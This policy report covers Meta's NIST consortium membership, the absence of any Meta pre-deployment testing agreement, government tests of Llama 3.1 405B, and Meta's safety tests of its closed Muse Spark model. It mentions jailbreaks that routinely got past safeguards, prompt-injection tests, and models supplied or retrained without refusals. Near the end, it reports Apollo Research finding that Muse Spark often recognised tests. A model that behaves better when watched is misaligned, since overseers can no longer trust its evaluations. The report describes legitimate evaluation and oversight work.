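# Meta, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and pre-deployment testing agreements

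## What joining the consortium committed Meta to

Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse AI models, has belonged since February 2024 to a research consortium at the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The consortium began as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), with more than 200 member organisations, to develop methods and guidelines for testing AI systems. Testing agreements are separate from membership. Each is a voluntary memorandum between one developer and the US government that sets out access to the developer's models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024. Meta was already in the consortium but signed no such agreement.

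NIST develops standards and methods of measurement for industries from construction to cybersecurity. It is a nonregulatory agency, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, so companies work with it by choice. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave it several new tasks, which NIST (2023) listed in a call for collaborators three days later: a companion to the framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. To carry out these tasks, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and announced it on 1 November 2023 at Britain's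 AI Safety Summit. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing "the testing, evaluations and guidelines" for safe AI.

These commitments reflected a worry that nobody had good ways to measure what the newest models could do. When the consortium launched, NIST quoted Laurie Locascio, then its director, as saying that with any new technology "we need to know how to measure its capabilities, its limitations, its impacts". Officials cared most about capabilities that could cause harm, such as helping someone to misuse chemistry or biology. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that governments should make sure companies have financial reasons to build secure systems, and that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review scares customers away.

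How much an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation depends on the kind of model. Training a model sets a very large number of internal values, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Meta's Muse Spark, only through the developer's own service. Once an open-weight model is released, a government body can test it without anyone's permission. In April 2026, NIST reported an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Before release, a tester needs the developer's cooperation for either kind, because the model is on the developer's own computers. After release, a developer can change or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

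### From letter of interest to member

On 2 November 2023, NIST published the formal call for participants, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency invited companies, universities, non-profit organisations and other government agencies to send a letter of interest. Each letter had to state the role the organisation would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use.

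NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) reported that it chose about 200 of the applicants. The notice contained no test of an applicant's safety record, and NIST committed to selecting organisations with complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". A place in the consortium therefore did not mean NIST had found that a company developed its models carefully.

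Each organisation that NIST selected then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. This is a standard contract in US law under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment and know-how to joint research. NIST could allow organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA to join under a separate agreement.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024. The inaugural list that NIST published included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Mastercard, the tractor maker Deere & Company and the New York Public Library. In a statement to NIST, which Crouse quoted, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that government, industry and civil society had to cooperate to develop "common standards around safe and trustworthy AI", and that Meta looked forward to "working closely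 with the AI Safety Institute". He did not mention any model, dataset or team that Meta would contribute.

### What a member owed

In the notice NIST set out four kinds of contribution that it expected from members:

- technical expertise in at least one field on a long list, which ran from AI safety, fairness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to psychometrics and economic analysis;
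- "models, data and/or products" to demonstrate ways of making AI systems safe and trustworthy;
- infrastructure for joint projects;
- space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

NIST also expected members to work with its staff and with one another. The notice sets no number of hours or people, and neither it nor the FAQs that NIST published for applicants mention a membership fee. Under the current rules in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the CRADA must identify every individual who takes part for an organisation, even informally or for a short time.

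The word "models" in the second item could look like a promise of access. I̶t̶ 

is not one. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said in the 2023 call that organisations could contribute "combinations of expertise, products, data and models", and each applicant proposed its own mix. The New York Public Library could hardly have joined if membership required an advanced model. NIST did hope to assess "test systems and prototypes" to inform its later work on measurement, so a member was free to volunteer something unfinished. But nothing in the notice or in NIST's published answers to applicants gives the agency a right to a member's unreleased models. The binding terms are in the CRADA itself, which NIST offered to qualifying applicants as a template.

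Meta agreed to help with research on testing, but not to hand over Llama or any other model for a test. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founding members, yet the institute later negotiated separate agreements with them to get access to their models, which would have been unnecessary if the CRADA had already provided it. The wording that members must now use in public, which NIST took from the amended CRADA of 2026, also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

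### The work, and Meta's share of it

The consortium divided its work among five groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images or sound that AI produces), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

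They presented three pieces of work there. One was a template for organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage risk, based on NIST's generative AI companion to its risk framework. Another dealt with how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and covered capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methods. The last concerned safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models that developers offer as a service. That part fitted closed models better than Llama, since people who download an open-weight model can run it outside any service that Meta controls. All three were groundwork for guidance and did not judge any particular company's model.

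No public record shows what Meta itself did, including which working groups it joined, whom it assigned to them, and whether it supplied a model or any data. In its account of the December meeting, NIST does not credit any of the work to a named member. Some members disclosed more. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source body within the Linux Foundation, listed all five groups and reported that people from the foundation's community had joined every one.

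Meta's silence is weak evidence that it was inactive, because there are so few public records of the consortium's work as a whole. In 2023 NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, published in May 2026, found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the group had been doing. That is slightly too harsh, given the published summary of the December meeting, but the summary is short and doesn't distinguish active members from nominal ones.

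### New terms and new names

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order. That March, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised CRADA. NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop described as a pivot away from "safety".

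The consortium kept its old name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. NIST also called for new members and broadened the consortium's purpose to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Six task groups replaced the original five. They cover draft standards for testing, the annotation of risks, evaluation methods, the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security, which NIST described as a restart of an earlier group. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their CRADA. NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening before.

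The amendment also makes it harder to learn what any member does, because a company in Meta's position can no longer freely describe its contribution. It limits members' public comments on the consortium to a single prepared statement, and NIST warned that it would act against anyone who went further. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them.

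The vocabulary changed again in the autumn, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name in relaying a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

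The consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium, but NIST's page for applicants, updated on 20 October 2026, now describes its subject as "a measurement science for super intelligence". The page's list of fields of expertise has dropped safety, fairness, responsible AI and red-teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. NIST still asks for "models, data, and/or products", but now to support the development of super intelligence systems. The page no longer includes the promise of open and transparent work, and NIST says it will give members the full list of activities.

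Meta remains a member, according to the list that NIST updated the same day. The list has about 190 entries, down from 290 members in December 2024. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, was on the first list but is not on this one. NIST has not explained the drop. It also has not said which members signed the 2026 amendment, so the list does not show whether Meta has accepted the new terms.

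## What the testing agreements gave the government

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies already belonged to the consortium, but only the new agreements gave the institute access to their models before the public could use them.

### The terms of August 2024

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute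 in February 2025) to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

UK AISI began pre-release testing before the US institute did. It tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute under a memorandum between the two bodies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop also noted that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The new agreements went further by letting the government examine the models itself.

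The agreements were still voluntary. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda are not legally binding and contrasted them with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that carried penalties and passed the state legislature the same week. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to California lawmakers with concerns about the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the institute agreement, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Neither Meta nor Google announced a federal agreement.

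In its short announcement, NIST left out most of the details needed to judge how strong the access was. It did not define a "major" new model or state how many days testers would have with one. It did not explain whether testers would receive a model's weights or only send it prompts, who would decide what to publish, or how either side could withdraw. It also did not mention any power to delay or block a release.

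In August 2024, Meta was not yet unusual in having no announced testing agreement. Google and Microsoft, also consortium members, had none either, and neither did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the first two agreements "just the start".

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute's first published test under the agreements was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Before the release, staff from the US and British institutes tested the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The findings became public on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

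In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they first ran trial versions of their tests on a small set of tasks to look for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After fixing these, they ran the full tests. In many of them the model worked as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The testers sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. It replied with some reasoning and a proposed action, which the testers' software carried out in an isolated computing environment before sending back the result. Testers using this method only need to send the model text and read its answers, so the developer can keep the model's weights on its own computers.

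The two institutes ran separate tests in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For comparison they also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The main scores were:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
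| UK: cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% average score | 48% average score |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% solved | 64% solved |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% solved | 35% solved |

On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved. Some gaps in the table are small. The gap on the American cybersecurity test is one challenge out of 40, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

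The US institute tested the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts on every type of question except those about reading tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings, so the public saw only part of the results even in this unusually open case.

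The US institute tested the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse), and most of them worked. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway. The institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and they did not treat the result as a reason to hold the model back.

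The testers also said they were not judging whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version, which might differ from the final one, in a few domains for a short time. Their tests cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a user who spent more might have got more out of the model. The comparisons between models were rough because the testers had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude. They planned longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed.

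Later models have overtaken these scores, but the test is still a useful record of what the agreement did. Government staff got early access and Anthropic got early findings, but Anthropic still decided whether to release the model. Outside testing did not depend on the agreement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also assessed this one, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. In December 2024 the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, covering the same domains except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

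### New agreements in May 2026

The testing continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. That September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had found security problems in the two companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post describing the improvements they made as a result. These improvements are better evidence of a practical benefit than the Sonnet report.

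On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the earlier ones, they covered testing before and after release, and joint research. The government had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The agreements' stated purpose had shifted from safety research towards national security, and NIST now also wanted them to help the government compare American AI with other countries'.

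NIST disclosed more about the testing than it had in 2024, including that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to help plan a cyberattack, and testers then can't tell whether it could have helped. A version that doesn't refuse shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, as the testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily did. This matters even more for an open-weight model like Llama, which users can retrain to stop refusing.

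The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test in the open. To check a model's advice about a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which may be secret. Other parts of the government hold much of that knowledge, and CAISI draws on it through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety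 Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Evaluators from across the government may take part in tests under the agreements, so a developer that signs with CAISI may also be opening its models to intelligence and defence staff.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's total seems to include tests on released models too, and NIST did not break it down by developer or date. OpenAI and Anthropic probably supplied most of the unreleased models, since the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were new, but NIST has not confirmed this.

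Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement to work with NIST on better methods of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and to develop shared datasets, frameworks and procedures. Microsoft signed an agreement with UK AISI at the same time, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Some of this resembles the consortium's work on methods, but Microsoft also agreed to let the government test the company's own advanced models.

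### Less and less in public

By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but were given no explanation. Neither article reported that the agreements themselves had ended.

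In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, where possible, publish it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

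Control of the centre was also shifting towards the White House. In about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to the report by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. One was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The other was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was also one of the officials behind the pause in publishing. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer deciding whether to sign in late 2026 was therefore considering an arrangement with closer political supervision than in 2024 and less chance that the public would see the results.

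### Membership and testing agreements compared

| | Consortium membership | Testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | NIST and each of more than 200 organisations | The US institute and one developer |
| Duties | Contribute expertise, data, models, products or facilities, in a mix the member proposes | Give access to major new models and take part in joint research |
| Model access | None required | Yes, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
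| Timing | Not tied to any release | Before and after release |
| Publication | Brief summaries by NIST; limits on members' comments since 2026 | Some detailed results in 2024; public reports paused in June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the published terms |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both consortium membership and a testing agreement from August 2024, and Google and Microsoft had both from 5 May 2026. After that date, Meta still had only its membership.

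## Which of Meta's Llama models government institutes tested

A developer without a testing agreement can still let a government examine a model early, informally or to keep a promise. By mid-2024 Meta had joined three sets of voluntary pledges on AI safety. British ministers understood one of them as a promise of early access, but the published wording of all three is weaker than that.

### What Meta had promised

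In July 2023 Meta and six other companies agreed a list of commitments with the Biden administration. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) covered internal and external red-teaming of new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The external testers were to include "independent domain experts", whom each company could choose. Neither the US nor the British institute existed yet, and the text gives no government body a right to test models. The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, which a company can do by sending a summary of its own results. The red-teaming pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a new Llama model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 fell outside it.

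Meta's account of its work on Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, fits these terms. Meta described risk assessments before release and red-teaming "with both external and internal experts". The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, criticised the testing as limited in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). But the companies' 2023 pledge set no minimum amount of testing, so even limited testing could satisfy it.

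In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models, according to Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Meta was not among them. It did take part in the session on safety testing at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, according to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Participants agreed that external tests should take place both before and after deployment, and that each government should ensure this for models "developed within their countries", which for Llama meant the United States. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models, but the published statement does not commit any company to giving an institute access.

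Ministers described the outcome more boldly. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that a week later the science department told Parliament it had welcomed companies' commitments "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". RNA News' *Top tech firms to let governments vet AI tools*, a press summary from the time, listed Meta among the companies that had agreed to this. The companies may have given verbal assurances that went further than the statement, or ministers may have read more into a vague discussion than the companies meant.

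The last set of pledges came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Meta was one of 16 organisations that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments took part in assessing their models, so a company could keep this promise by reporting that governments had taken no part. The firmest clause covered the companies' own decisions, committing them to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

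### The search for a test before release

In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet given access to their unreleased models. A month later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the report in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee wrote that refusing access would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused and give the developer's reasons.

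According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, a Meta spokesperson had already given a reason, arguing that Meta was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations. The Bletchley statement gives this argument some support, because it made each government responsible for overseeing tests of models developed in its own country. But UK AISI's testing was voluntary, so there was no British regulation to comply with, and the British and American institutes had just agreed to work together. When the American institute announced its first testing agreements that August, Meta had not signed one either.

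Other companies also had doubts about pre-deployment testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and people at the AI companies worried that it could leak trade secrets and delay releases. But Anthropic and OpenAI both gave UK AISI early access to models before the end of 2024. There is no known report of such access to a Llama model.

An institute may have tested a Llama model without anyone announcing it. The British government told the committee in January 2025 that details of UK AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive (Whittaker, *Governance of AI*). The government was still working to secure agreements on access to models before and after release (Wiggin, *Governance of AI*). By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by the technology minister, Narayan (2025,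 *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked in January 2026 whether Meta and three other companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one advanced model before deployment, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), but did not name it. Given Politico's report, it was probably Gemini. In April 2024 the institute also tested five models that were already public, looking at cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the institute gave the models colours instead of names, so outsiders can't tell whether one was a Llama. It's only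 a guess that one was, based on Meta's models being freely available by then and easy to include.

According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Meta is therefore not the only developer that hasn't given UK AISI early access to a model, although Anthropic has a public record of earlier cooperation and Meta doesn't.

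### The joint test of Llama 3.1 405B

The clearest confirmed government test of a Llama model took place after release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024 and called it the first open-source model at the frontier of AI. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it on behalf of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of nine countries and the European Union. The institutes wanted to practise testing a model together before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 November. In a fact sheet on the network's launch, NIST called the exercise a pilot for broader joint tests.

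The institutes used three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems;
- SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something;
- MMMLU, which tests performance in 14 languages.

All three institutes ran the first two benchmarks. Their scores appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

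| Institute | GSM8K: correct answers | SQuAD2.0: F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before corrections) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model needs to do well on both to score highly.

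On the maths problems, each team first showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the first results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared their code and the model's replies, and found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how long a reply it allowed. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

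The same model scored 9.4 points higher on the same reading comprehension benchmark in the American team's test than in the British team's, because of deliberate choices about how to prompt it. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions and didn't have it reason step by step. Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team's worked examples were all in English, and the network suggested using examples in each language next time, with help from native speakers.

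None of this testing measured whether Llama could help someone cause harm. The network wrote that it was exploring methods rather than producing "novel or safety-oriented results", and accepted that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The same autumn, American and British testers tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skill in biology and hacking. They could have run those tests on Llama without asking Meta, but they did not include it among the models they compared with Claude.

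The lessons about method still matter for tests of dangerous abilities. If the wrong settings can lower a model's score on school maths by six points, a similar error in a test of weapons knowledge could make a dangerous model look harmless. Institutes that can all run the same model have a chance of catching the error.

### Whether open weights make an agreement unnecessary

An open-weight developer could reasonably question what a testing agreement would add, since any institute can download the model and run it on its own computers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, but a national institute can afford the equipment to run it. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves, whereas with a closed model they depend on the developer to supply a version without them. They can also repeat the test years later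 with better methods, and publish the results without the company's consent. And they know they are testing the same model the public has. The testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned that their early version might differ from the final one.

Meta's case for openness is broader, and its reported reason for not giving UK AISI access was about jurisdiction. In the safety policy it published for the Bletchley summit, Meta (2023) presented its earlier releases as proof that a company can share AI openly and responsibly. The following March, in a response to a US government consultation on open models, Meta (2024) called itself "not dogmatic" about openness and said it had sometimes withheld tools because the risks were too high. It pointed to its licence, which prohibits various harmful uses, and to Llama Guard, a safeguard that developers can combine with its models. It also strongly supported NIST's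 work on defining risks. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, added that open models help researchers make discoveries and governments deliver better services, and announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on national security.

Publishing weights has real benefits. For example, an agency that handles secrets can run an open-weight model without sending anything to an outside company. Almost all of these benefits would remain if a government institute could test each major model for a few weeks before its weights were published, so the case for publishing weights is compatible with a testing agreement.

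The timing of a test matters a great deal because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Suppose testers discover, a week before release, that a new Llama can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen once someone has retrained it to stop refusing. Meta could still postpone the release, try to train the dangerous knowledge out of the model, offer it only through its own service with filters, or abandon it. No testing agreement would force Meta to do any of these things, but it promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its own thresholds.

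If the testers discover the same thing a week after release, Meta can take the files off its website and publish a corrected version, but neither step changes the copies that people have already downloaded and passed on. Anyone who wants help with a pathogen will keep the old version, ignore the licence and leave out Llama Guard. The government can warn laboratories and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, but it can't fix the model. The developer of a closed model could block such requests for every user or withdraw the model, so people could misuse it only during that first week.

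An early test is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, other things being equal. How much more useful depends on whether the testers would find the danger in time. The testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only a limited period, and people often learn how to get more out of a model months after its release. Testers would also need the weights, or a version with the safeguards already removed. If other open-weight models can already give the same help, holding back one more prevents little harm.

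These are good reasons not to expect too much from early testing, and perhaps not to require it for every small model. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, similarly recommended that the government set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before developers make their weights widely available. Such criteria might have let Meta release a small Llama model immediately but required it to wait for testing before releasing the 405-billion-parameter model.

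The case for doing without an agreement rests on weights that anyone can download, so it doesn't cover Meta's newer, closed Muse models.

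## Meta's closed Muse models and the pressure to sign

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. Unlike the Llama models, it was closed. Meta claimed that it matched Llama 4 Maverick, the company's previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power, as Fortune (2026) reported. People could use it only through the company's assistant, Meta AI. Meta offered no API, which would have let outside software send the model thousands of questions and record the answers.

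A government institute could therefore question the model only through the assistant, where Meta's instructions and filters affect the answers. It needed Meta's help to test the model itself, even after release.

Meta later opened part of the Muse family. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under an open-source licence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also said developers would get access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. These steps make it easier to test a Muse model after its release but don't make testing before release any easier.

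### Meta's own tests of Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 20 days after the launch, gives the evidence behind the decision to release the model. Meta tested the model alone, the complete Meta AI assistant, and a "helpful-only" version without safety training. Other developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards to CAISI, so Meta already had the kind of model that government testers would want.

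Meta judges catastrophic risks under its own policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the policy's threat scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills managing complex chemical or biological work. Meta put Muse Spark without safeguards in this category for chemistry and biology. Meta had not shown that the model would enable an attack, but the model's scores were too high to rule that out. On some questions about biology and fixing failed laboratory work, Muse Spark did far better than human experts.

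Meta also tested for help with the practical steps of an attack, and compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models that its scorecard calls A, B and C:

| Tested area | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta then made the assistant refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse. The assistant scored 98.0% on BioTIER, a benchmark of refusals, against 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison may favor Meta because it tested its rivals' models through their APIs, without any extra filters in their consumer apps. With these safeguards in place, Meta lowered its rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Its chief AI officer and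 its director of alignment and risk were the key decision-makers on the ratings.

Meta had not fully tested whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced experts develop a new kind of biological weapon. It thought the risk might be similar, but put off the full assessment until a future deployment called for it. Government specialists could probably have helped with that assessment.

Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the final tests, after preliminary risk assessments and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. A testing agreement with Meta would therefore need to specify whether "before release" means before the general launch or before users get early versions.

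### The outsiders Meta invited

Meta also used outside testers. A team of human red-teamers found a handful of jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested Muse Spark against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded on the first try 6.7% of the time, versus 1.2% or less for the three rival models in Meta's comparison. Meta said that Muse Spark's defences were still maturing, and that most of the attacks it had studied depended on connections to outside tools that Meta AI did not yet offer.

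Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a task is a test. A model that does this may behave better in tests than it would with real users, which makes good results hard to trust.

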